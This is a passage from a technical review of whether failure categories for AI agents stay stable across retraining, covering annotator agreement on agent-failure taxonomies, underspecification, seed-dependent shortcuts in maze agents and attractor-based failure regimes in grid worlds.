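The labelling errors above were hypothetical, but judges disagree often enough in practice for such errors to matter. Cemri and colleagues (2025) reported a κ of 0.88 for the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, one of the best-known recent taxonomies of failures in agent systems built on language models. They developed its 14 failure modes, which fall into three groups, through repeated rounds of labelling and comparison.

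Luan and colleagues derived four broader categories from that taxonomy and had three people label all 536 failures independently. On average, two annotators chose the same main category for 90% of failures. But Fleiss' κ was only 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. Annotators could also give a failure several categories, and for "repeated or stalled progress", the category closest to loss of direction, κ was 0.37. That is slightly lower than for the two CoinRun agents in the worked example, even though the annotators all saw the same recordings. The annotators found it hard to tell when a justified retry becomes pointless repetition, so the guide now requires evidence that the current plan can't succeed.

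Other taxonomies from 2026 show a similar range of agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a κ of 0.40 on one dimension of failure in multi-agent systems. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models labelled failures in six tasks, and κ for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. The paper attributes low agreement on two of the tasks to more complex lists of categories. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.94 for pairs of people labelling failed coding agents. A language model assisted with the annotation, so some of the agreement may come from shared suggestions.

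High κ values often come after researchers revise the categories to reduce disagreement. The annotators for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) began with a κ of about 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because of borderline cases. Agreement on failure names between a person and a language model later reached 0.72 for examples from the literature and 0.81 for examples from GitHub. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates the revision. If four language models fall short of an average κ of 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. This helps produce clear definitions, but when revision stops because κ is high enough, that κ will tend to be higher than agreement on a fresh sample.

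Language models may also judge some policies more leniently than others. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They did not study failure categories, but a judge with the same tendency could make two policies appear to fail differently only because it was more lenient with one of them. It would help detect this if people labeled a sample from every policy without knowing which policy produced each failure.

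### Categories coined from one policy's failures

A list of failure categories may not fit a new policy, even if judges agree perfectly when applying it, because researchers usually build such lists from the failures they have observed. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts read complete records of agents attempting research tasks and grouped the failures they saw until no new types appeared. They then refined the categories until three experts reached consensus on a sample of 50 records. That makes the list thorough for those agents, but an agent from another training run could still fail in a way none of them did.

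If a judge has to sort a retrained policy's failures into the old list of categories, the failures can look more or less stable than they are. Suppose the list, drawn from the first policy's failures, contains only "shortcut" and "freezes", and the retrained policy runs back and forth between two objects. The judge will probably choose "freezes", and the categories will look stable because the list had no better option. A very specific category can instead hide a similarity. "Attacks villagers that look like trees" may score zero on a retrained Minecraft agent that attacks houses for much the same reason.

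An evaluator can check how well a list of failure categories fits by having people describe the errors before they see the list. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), people first described the errors in their own words. Of these errors, 93.4% matched one of the taxonomy's detailed labels and 98.1% matched one of its broader categories. Broader categories fit more errors partly because they are less specific. Annotators who could see the list also agreed more on the broader categories, with a label overlap of 0.82 compared with 0.73 for the detailed labels.

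*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes another safeguard. The researchers had language models write a one-sentence cause for each failure, grouped the sentences into categories, and then had two separate panels apply the categories to 182 held-out failed trials from a range of tasks and models. To test whether a taxonomy survives retraining, an evaluator could instead hold out whole training runs, write the categories from the remaining runs, and let judges answer "none of these" when they label failures from either group. If judges rarely choose that answer for the runs used to write the categories but often choose it for the held-out runs, the categories describe those original runs better than they describe the training recipe.

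## Why training runs with equal scores can fail differently

Policies with equal training scores can behave differently in new conditions because the score reflects only what a policy does under training conditions. This is why whole training runs need to be held out. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on new data like the training data. Training returns one of these predictors, and the score does not determine which.

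Underspecification differs from a *structural* failure, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, doctors draw ink around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, so a network trained on their photographs scores best if it relies on the ink. Every well-trained network should then have the same flaw. If the training recipe is underspecified, however, retrained networks may have different flaws. A *stress test*, which uses inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, can reveal them.

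D'Amour and colleagues trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones, so developers could not have relied on ordinary scores to pick the more robust networks.

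The networks' accuracy varied less on other stress tests. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness, and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Despite this nearly equal accuracy, two networks gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since the networks got only about 26% of ObjectNet right and two networks can both be wrong but give different answers.

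### Going right or going to the coin

An agent with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor and moves one square at a time, and in training the coin is always at the right-hand end. The agent computes a score *s* = *a* + *bx*, where *x* is 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. It then moves right with probability 1 / (1 + e^−s).

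In training, both inputs are always 1, so *s* = *a* + *b*. A standard learning step changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it changes *a* and *b* by the same amount. Training can raise *a* + *b*, but *a* − *b* keeps its initial value. When an evaluator moves the coin to the left-hand end, *s* becomes *a* − *b*.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial a and b | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | −2 and 2 |
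| Trained a and b | 4.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| Chance of moving right, coin on the right | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Chance of moving right, coin on the left | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |

The agents from runs 1, 2 and 3 collect the coin equally well in training. After the coin moves, the first takes the shortcut and goes to the wrong end, the second wanders, and the third goes to the coin.

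D'Amour and colleagues found the same structure in a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives the same growth rate as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. The starting value of D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned. Some of the resulting forecasts of peak infections differed by orders of magnitude.

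One recipe can therefore produce policies that fail differently, though it may not do so often. In the corridor, how often each failure appears across runs depends on how widely the initial weights vary. If the weights always started close to zero, every run would wander like run 2. The epidemic forecasts also changed with the distribution of starting values. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints" and that general comparisons need several seeds. The policy reading is therefore the safe default until someone has retrained.

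### What decides between equal solutions

Real networks have many sources of randomness, and researchers disagree about which matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites two studies in which initial weights affected predictions more than data order did, and one that found the opposite.

The order of importance may be unclear because almost any early disturbance is enough to make two runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fixed every source of randomness while training small image-recognition networks. At a chosen moment they copied the network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both to the end on the same data in the same order. They then moved in a straight line from one final set of weights to the other and recorded how far the training error rose above the level expected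 from the two ends. This rise is called the *loss barrier*, and a high one means that the copies ended in separate regions of weight space, often called basins.

Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

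Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same thing, because reordering a network's neurons rearranges its weights without changing its output. Kwok and colleagues therefore tried to match up the neurons of each pair. The barriers did not shrink, and the networks' internal representations also differed, so the networks probably computed different things. But the experiments did not test whether they failed differently under distribution shift.

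Networks already trained on another dataset were far more stable during further training (*fine-tuning*). An evaluator who fine-tunes one pretrained network ten times will therefore probably see less variation than one who trains ten networks from scratch. However, on two of the language tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, the version of BERT with the most pretraining had the highest barriers.

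In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect its training data, which creates the feedback loop seen in the Breakout experiments. Suppose the coin lies at the left-hand end in one of every hundred training episodes. A supervised network would learn from these examples regardless of what it had learned before. An agent with run 1's weights moves left on fewer than 2% of its steps, so it almost never reaches that coin or collects the reward that would strengthen *b*. An agent with run 2's weights reaches it about half the time.

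It is hard to say how much this loop contributes to differences between real agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents settled on different colour channels, but their seeds changed both the initial weights and the training levels, and each agent then gathered its own data.

### Separate regions, separate shortcuts

Basins matter to an evaluator only if policies in different basins fail differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found such differences between language models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by the barriers between them on ordinary validation data and found two clusters.

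They then gave the models sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "the dog scared the cat", although the main words are the same. The 12 models in the smaller cluster were right on an average of 9.6% of such pairs, and the models in the larger cluster on 30.1%. The larger cluster was more prone to accept any clause that appears whole in the first sentence, such as concluding "the dog barked" from "if the dog barked, the cat ran". The clusters failed differently even though their average accuracy on ordinary data was 83.9% and 84.4%.

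Those two averages differ by half a point, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so a developer with many runs to compare might have noticed the gap. A run's cluster only partly predicts its behaviour, because accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster.

Longer training does not necessarily bring the clusters together. In a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. If that holds elsewhere, developers could predict early in a run which shortcut the final model will use.

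Models trained in other ways did not split like this. Among 48 models that Juneja and colleagues trained to judge grammar, only one lay outside the main cluster, and it did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining, showed no clear clusters. Training BERT's final layer before the rest of the network removed most of the clustering.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found similarly mixed results in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They trained networks to tell whether two objects in an image were identical, then tested them on new kinds of object. For two combinations of network and training images, most seeds did well, but one in five did much worse in the first and two in five in the second. No other combination split like this, but if 12% of runs fall into a minority cluster, as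 with BERT, a sample of five seeds will miss that cluster about half the time.

### Reasons to expect similar failures

Underspecification means that several solutions would score equally well, but training may reach only a few of them. Every training recipe has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others. In the corridor, suppose the coin is so small on the screen that its input is 0.2 instead of 1. Each learning step now changes *b* only a fifth as much as *a*. If training continues until the agents again move right 99.3% of the time, all three, including the one that previously went to the coin, will move right on at least 97% of steps after the coin moves left. None of them learns to go to the coin, although doing so would still earn a perfect score in training.

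This could explain why Langosco and colleagues saw the same CoinRun behaviour across seeds. Juneja and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work in image recognition points overwhelmingly to separate runs reaching the same basin, once researchers have matched up the neurons.

Jordan also objects that much of the apparent variation between runs comes from the test set. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half had been lucky with particular images, and were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half.

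To estimate the real variation, he subtracts what chance would produce:

real variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. The last term is the variance that would remain if each run's errors on different images were independent. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors would give 0.145, so the real standard deviation, with that variance removed, is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan's figure is 0.033.

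His result is like share stability without case stability, because the runs had almost the same error rate but made many of their errors on different images. For instance, 36.2% of runs got one image right and the rest got it wrong.

Jordan also reports exceptions. Networks trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64 had real differences, estimated at 0.52 points, and so did fine-tuned copies of BERT-large, at 2.08 points. Distribution shift is the exception that matters most for failure taxonomies. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Jordan says the reason is unknown.

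D'Amour and colleagues found the same contrast. They compared the spread in accuracy among their 50 networks with the spread expected if errors were distributed randomly among them. The spread on ordinary photographs was consistent with chance (p = 0.203), but the spread on ObjectNet was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.002). The two papers therefore largely agree that standard image networks differ little on familiar data and more on unfamiliar data. They don't settle how much more. A quarter of a point on sketches would rarely affect a decision, but 2.4 points on pixelated images might.

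### What to look for in retrained agents

Jordan's split test also works for failure categories. An evaluator could train ten policies with equal training scores, run them all on the same shifted levels, and calculate each policy's share of shortcut failures separately for odd- and even-numbered levels. If policies with a high share on one half also have a high share on the other, the policies really differ. If the shares on the two halves are unrelated, the differences are probably noise. With ten policies, a correlation below about 0.63 could easily be chance.

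The size of the spread also helps show whether policies differ by more than chance. Suppose every policy fails the same 100 levels, and each level is equally likely to produce a shortcut or a loss of direction in any run. Chance alone would give the policies' shortcut shares a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If half the levels produced a shortcut in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, the standard deviation would be only 3 points. The mixed recipe described earlier, with shares of 70% and 30%, has a standard deviation of 20 points, far more than chance would produce.

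If the policies fall into two groups with few in between, that would suggest the runs found separate solutions, as with BERT. One narrow group would suggest a shared solution, provided there were enough runs to reveal a minority. To test whether inductive bias explains why the runs agree, the evaluator could then make the coin larger in the training images and retrain. If all the new policies go to the coin, its visibility probably determined what they learned. If only some do, the initial weights or the data each agent gathered must also matter.

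## Maze and grid-world agents retrained with new seeds

Deep reinforcement learning researchers usually train several agents with the same training setup, but mainly to average their scores. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined agents that play Atari games and describes itself as the first study of how much individual trained agents vary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied individual agents on a much larger scale, training more than 1,000 maze agents and testing them on over 10 million episodes. They recorded separately for each agent which object it headed for and how well it got there.

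### A maze that takes 40 minutes to learn

The retraining study began with an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent generally chose the gem. Runs with different seeds gave the same result, so this preference looked like a stable shortcut. If the developers wanted the agent to find lines, it had learned to follow colour instead.

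However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that objects can disappear when the game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels per side before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased a line about half the time, but a gem only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of loss are independent, the gem was the only visible object in roughly 40% of the levels. Any competent agent would choose the gem in those levels, whatever it had learned, so the test probably created some of the agreement between seeds.

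They built a simpler version to remove this problem. The maze always has 5 × 5 squares and no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours and stay visible after the picture shrinks. A training run takes about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours. For each experiment, they typically trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, then tested them all on the same 1,000 new levels.

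They measured capability by the average number of steps an agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, while one moving randomly needs about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reaches a given object first. Because an agent can also cross an object by accident, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20% of episodes. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference for an object and 20% as a full preference for the other.

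Both measurements are needed because an agent that wanders at random reaches each object first about half the time, and so does a capable agent that doesn't care which one it reaches. Only the number of steps tells them apart. The average number of steps can still be misleading, because an agent that takes 4 steps on 60% of levels and gets stuck for the full 500 on the rest averages about 200. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw such agents.

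### One set of agents, two verdicts

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and remained capable, so "follows colour" seemed to describe agents produced by this training recipe. Several others were just as capable but had no preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Most agents in both groups stayed capable. This suggests that the seed determines whether an agent appears to follow shape or colour. With a blue line, some agents lost capability, so a third evaluator might have concluded that this was the main risk.

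The between-run correlation ρ would also differ between these tests. If every agent chose the gem 80% of the time, ρ would be 0. If half the agents chose it 80% of the time and half 20%, the variance of their rates would be 0.09 and ρ would be 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. That is the maximum for two equal groups in this maze, because even an agent with a full preference crosses the wrong object in a fifth of episodes. Calculating ρ from single episodes would therefore understate how completely the agents had split, a problem an evaluator can avoid by sorting each agent by its overall preference.

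### Red and green channels

The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears at full strength in both the red and the green grid. Whether the other test objects are visible against a black background depends on which grid the agent uses.

| Choice | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
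| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line or green line | Red line only | Green line only |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents relying on the green channel choose the green line over the gem, and that those relying on the red channel choose the gem because they can't detect the green line.

They conclude that the misgeneralization comes mainly from this arbitrary choice of channel. The channel determines what the agent can detect, but it doesn't explain why an agent using the green channel prefers the green line to the gem. Both appear in that channel at the same brightness, so the agent is apparently choosing between them by their shape or by the number of pixels they cover.

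The first 100 agents also fit the explanation only partly. Those that chose the gem over the green line should have been using the red channel and so should have chosen the red line over the gem, but few did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the maze's textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels and can make an object easier to detect in one channel than in another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. Whether the red-line test revealed the differences between seeds therefore depended on the backgrounds used in training.

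The black backgrounds also allowed a more direct check. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line use the green channel, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), though 44% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem remains unexplained.

Agent-8894, named after its seed, clearly broke the pattern. It preferred the green line to the red line, but also the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to look for lines first and green second. An evaluator who classified it as "relies on the green channel" from the first choice would have mispredicted the second.

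In a later experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears in only one color channel, so they expected the agents to make the same choice when offered a yellow line and a red gem. About half went for each, and the researchers say they don't know why.

Other tests of the same agents may help explain the split. Some agents chose the red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which is more than even a full preference for red should produce if they crossed the other line as often as they crossed an invisible object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treat them as walls. Since yellow contains green, some agents might also avoid the yellow line and go to the gem, while others go to the line because of its shape. No one has tested this. The split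 still shows that removing one known ambiguity from a recipe does not guarantee that retrained agents will agree.

### Unusual agents among 512

For their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, which gives an agent more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and capability for each pair. They then searched the 11,264 results for unusual agents by sorting them and running clustering and outlier-detection programs.

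The agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line was one of several such finds. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had trained on a white line but didn't prefer it to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, which these agents apparently ignored. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability when the maze contained two white lines, although each was the object it had learned to reach. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one color channel.

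Agent-410 and Agent-1278 both very strongly preferred blue lines. When offered a red line and a green line, Agent-410 still reached one competently, but Agent-1278 broke down. A test would therefore put them in different failure categories only if it did not include a blue line.

A search this wide will always find some extreme results, and *Let's Play Again* warns of a similar problem when researchers choose which seeds to report. Because 1,000 levels measure a preference to within about 3 percentage points, sampling error matters mainly for weak preferences. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss this circle as almost certainly a statistical artefact because all the preferences were close to 50%.

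The rarity of each kind of agent is less certain, because what counted as unusual was decided after the results were seen, and one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even one capable agent that departs from the common pattern breaks inventory stability, although share stability may still hold approximately.

### What the seed changed

The seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, so two agents may have chosen different channels because they started with different weights, or because one happened to see more levels in which the line stood out in green. Varying both is appropriate for estimating what another training run would produce, because a new run would normally change both. However, it does not show whether developers would have to hold the initial weights or the training levels constant to get the same behaviour again.

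A crossed design could separate the effects of initial weights from those of training levels. Researchers could train an agent on each of the 100 combinations of ten sets of initial weights and ten sets of training levels, then see whether agents with the same initial weights or agents with the same levels behave more alike. This would take about 67 GPU hours in the small maze.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, computed an optimal policy for a task and recorded its action in every state. They then trained several networks with different seeds to imitate these actions, so every network learned from the same data. A verification program worked out every state each network could reach and the probability of each transition. This let them select networks that behaved identically in the original environment but gave different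 importance to the input features.

When Gross and colleagues changed the environment, an ensemble of networks trained on the same data with different seeds could be more reliable than picking one of them. Pooling the networks' choices only helps if they sometimes choose differently, so they must have stopped behaving identically after the shift. Different seeds are therefore enough to produce different behaviour in new conditions. But these networks learned by imitation, and the study measured whether they achieved the objective, not what kinds of failure they showed.

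The maze experiments are also limited because Ramanauskas and Şimşek used one learning algorithm and one type of network, and published the work as a workshop paper. They acknowledge that a 5 × 5 maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully, and they expect agents in richer visual environments to show real preferences between colour and shape. Their result is strong evidence that seeds can change an agent's target, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in larger systems.

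### Where a grid-world agent ends up

Average episode length can show that a maze agent is failing to reach its goal, but not what it does instead. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) classifies these failures in grids small enough to examine completely. The agent receives its own coordinates and those of a goal square, and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. A network estimates how valuable each position is for reaching that goal. In testing, the agent always takes the greedy action, which is to move to the neighbouring square with the highest estimated value.

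The agent and the grid are both deterministic, so each square has exactly one successor for a given goal. Because the grid is finite, every path must eventually revisit a square. Each path therefore ends at the goal, in a loop, or on a square where the agent keeps pushing against a wall. Such an endpoint is an *attractor*, and its *basin* is the set of squares whose paths lead to it.

An agent in a corridor of eight squares, with the goal on square 8, might move right from squares 1, 6 and 7 and left from squares 2 to 5. It reaches the goal from squares 6 and 7, but from squares 1 to 5 it ends up stepping back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. The goal's basin contains squares 6 to 8, or 37.5% of the corridor, and the loop's basin contains the other five squares, or 62.5%.

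Dash sorts each combination of a trained agent and a goal into one of four categories, called regimes. The rules use the size of the goal's basin, the size of the largest other basin, and a measure of fragmentation:

F = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is each basin's share of the squares, and the sum runs over all basins. F is the probability that two squares picked at random (possibly the same one twice) lead to different attractors. The counts below cover 7,760 combinations from 100 training runs.

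| Regime | Rule | Count | Share | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-dominant | Goal's basin covers at least 75% | 1,351 | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| Competitor-dominated | Largest other basin covers at least 50% and is larger than the goal's | 4,196 | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Fragmented | F is at least 0.3, goal's basin under 75%, largest other basin under 50% | 1,905 | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Partial or contested | Everything else | 308 | 4.0% | 55.4% |

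The corridor agent is competitor-dominated because it ends up in its loop from 62.5% of the squares. If a single move changes so that the agent goes right from square 4, it steps back and forth between 4 and 5 when it starts on either, and between 1 and 2 when it starts further left. The basins then cover 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% of the corridor, F is 0.66, and the agent is classed as fragmented. It still reaches the goal from the same two starting squares and fails from the same five. A retrained agent can therefore change category while failing in the same cases, so evaluators should publish the basin sizes as well as the labels.

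### Twenty seeds in five settings

Dash trained 20 agents in each of five settings. Three used an open 8 × 8 grid, one used a 12 × 12 grid, and one added walls with a narrow passage to the 8 × 8 grid. Most settings used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the value of a square towards that of the next square. One used Monte Carlo learning, which adjusts values only after an episode ends, based on the reward from the whole episode. In one of the TD settings, goals were at the edge of the grid more often.

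In the basic setting, with TD learning and goals chosen uniformly, the agents reached the goal from an average of 44% of starting positions. The 20 agents were trained the same way, but their success rates ranged from 26% to 67%. The range was wider when edge goals were chosen more often, from 15% to 70%. The choice of test cases can't explain these differences, because Dash tested every possible pair of start and goal.

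Training success gave only limited warning. The next table shows four of the 20 seeds.

| Seed | Success in last 100 training episodes | Success in the full test |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53% | 67% |
| 7 | 68% | 53% |
| 18 | 31% | 59% |
| 11 | 49% | 26% |

Across all 20 seeds, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.45. Some of the mismatch is noise, since a success rate measured over 100 episodes is accurate only to within about 10 points. But a developer comparing seeds 16 and 11 by recent training success would have seen almost no difference, even though one agent succeeds more than twice as often as the other.

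For success as a whole, ρ is only about 0.07 in this setting. Most of the variation is within each agent, which reliably reaches some goals and almost never reaches others. For example, one trained agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every starting position, but when the goal was at (4, 3), one diagonal step away, it got stuck in a loop from most of them. When the goal was at (7, 3), it always ended up in one of several attractors and never succeeded. ρ can thus be small even when runs differ in ways that any user would notice.

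The recipe clearly affects how often each regime occurs, as Dash's breakdown by setting shows.

| Setting | Goal-dominant | Competitor-dominated | Fragmented | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, TD | 34.1% | 50.8% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| 8 × 8, TD, more edge goals | 35.2% | 54.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 8 × 8, Monte Carlo | 5.7% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| 12 × 12, TD | 9.6% | 64.9% | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| 8 × 8 with narrow passage, TD | 11.0% | 36.7% | 49.3% | 3.0% |

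Fragmentation is more than four times as common with Monte Carlo learning as with TD learning on the same open grid. The overall counts don't show this difference. They also depend on the choice of settings, because the larger grid has more possible goals and accounts for 37% of all the combinations.

Dash doesn't break the regimes down by seed, even in the appendices, so the 9.4% of fragmented cases in the basic setting could come from all 20 agents equally or mostly from a few. Goal-dominance, however, must vary a good deal. If average success within each regime were the same for every agent, about 64% of goals would be goal-dominant for the best agent and about 10% for the worst. This estimate is rough and doesn't show how the remaining goals divide between competitor-dominated and fragmented. The study also didn't check whether the same goal falls into the same regime in different runs.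 The experiments saved results for each goal, so both this check and the breakdown by seed could be done without more training.

Dash defines *local goal support* as the fraction of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps into it. In every run, an agent with zero support can never reach the goal, because the last step must come from a neighbouring square. In the basic setting, a rule that predicted failure whenever support was 50% or less was right for 92.1% of the goals it flagged, and it found 92.9% of the goals with low success.

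To test this within individual runs, Dash calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen low-success goal has less local support than a randomly chosen other goal, with ties counting half. Chance would give 0.5. The mean was above 0.9 in all five settings, and the lowest value for any of the 100 agents was 0.80. Retraining changes which goals an agent fails, but a failing goal still tends to have weak local support. A diagnostic rule based on local support may therefore carry over to a new run better than a list of failures from an earlier one.

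An agent can fail to reach a goal even when the goal has full support, meaning that the agent steps into it from all four neighbouring squares. In the basic setting, Dash found 34 such goals away from the edge that the agent reached from fewer than three quarters of all starting positions. Loops or walls further away had trapped the agent before it came close.

### Competing attractors are not always shortcuts

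Competitor-dominated failures resemble shortcut failures because most paths lead to one wrong place. An agent that always runs to the end wall of a CoinRun level would also produce a single large basin. Fragmented failures look more like loss of direction, since where the agent ends up depends on where it starts.

But a shortcut also requires a feature that coincided with the intended goal during training. Dash's agents trained with goals all over the grid, so no particular square or loop consistently coincided with the goal. Their attractors may instead be places where the network's value estimates are wrong. An agent that reaches one loops or keeps pushing against a wall, and an observer watching one episode would usually call that loss of direction, whether the regime is competitor-dominated or fragmented.

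The regimes also summarize paths from every starting square, so a single failed episode can't be assigned to one. An agent could pursue shortcuts and still count as fragmented if it headed for a different proxy from each part of the grid.

An evaluator could look for real shortcuts by changing the grid. If an attractor moves when some visible object moves, the agent is probably following that object. If the attractor stays in the same place for many different goals, the agent is probably ignoring the goal it received. Dash's agents see only coordinates, so the first test would need an environment with visible objects, but the second could use the existing policies.

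The test also involves no distribution shift in the usual sense, because it uses the same grid and goals as training. The 8 × 8 grid has 4,032 pairs of start and goal, and each agent trained for 500 episodes, so it began from at most about 12% of them. Many of these failures probably reflect unfinished learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found that a grid-world agent learned in distinct stages, heading for a corner before it learned to go straight to its goal. If runs reach such stages at different times, agents stopped after the same number of episodes may differ at that point but agree after more training.

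### Other maze studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on goal misgeneralization varies the training setup more than the seed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses mazes in which a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The paper varies α, the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere.

They prove that a small α leaves the goal undetermined. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner can only lose reward on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training that accepts any policy within ε of the best score may return this one. The proof shows that training can accept such a policy, but not how often a training run would find it.

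In the experiments, ordinary training produced mice that ignored the cheese unless it was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. In a similar maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, having the cheese off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent this. Training that seeks out levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score raised the share of informative levels and usually prevented the failure at lower values of α.

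The published curves average over several seeds, eight in the corner maze. An average halfway between success and failure could come from eight agents that perform similarly, or from some that mostly succeed and others that mostly fail. The difference matters most near the threshold, where the reward only just favours the cheese. The researchers also mapped how performance changes with the position of the cheese, but only for the first of the eight seeds.

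The same policy can also pursue different targets in different levels. Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the corner even when training placed the cheese anywhere in a small region around it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) sampled 10,000 mazes for each of 15 trained networks and analysed only those where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time. An evaluator who compares retrained agents on different mazes could easily mistake this variation between mazes for an effect of the seed.

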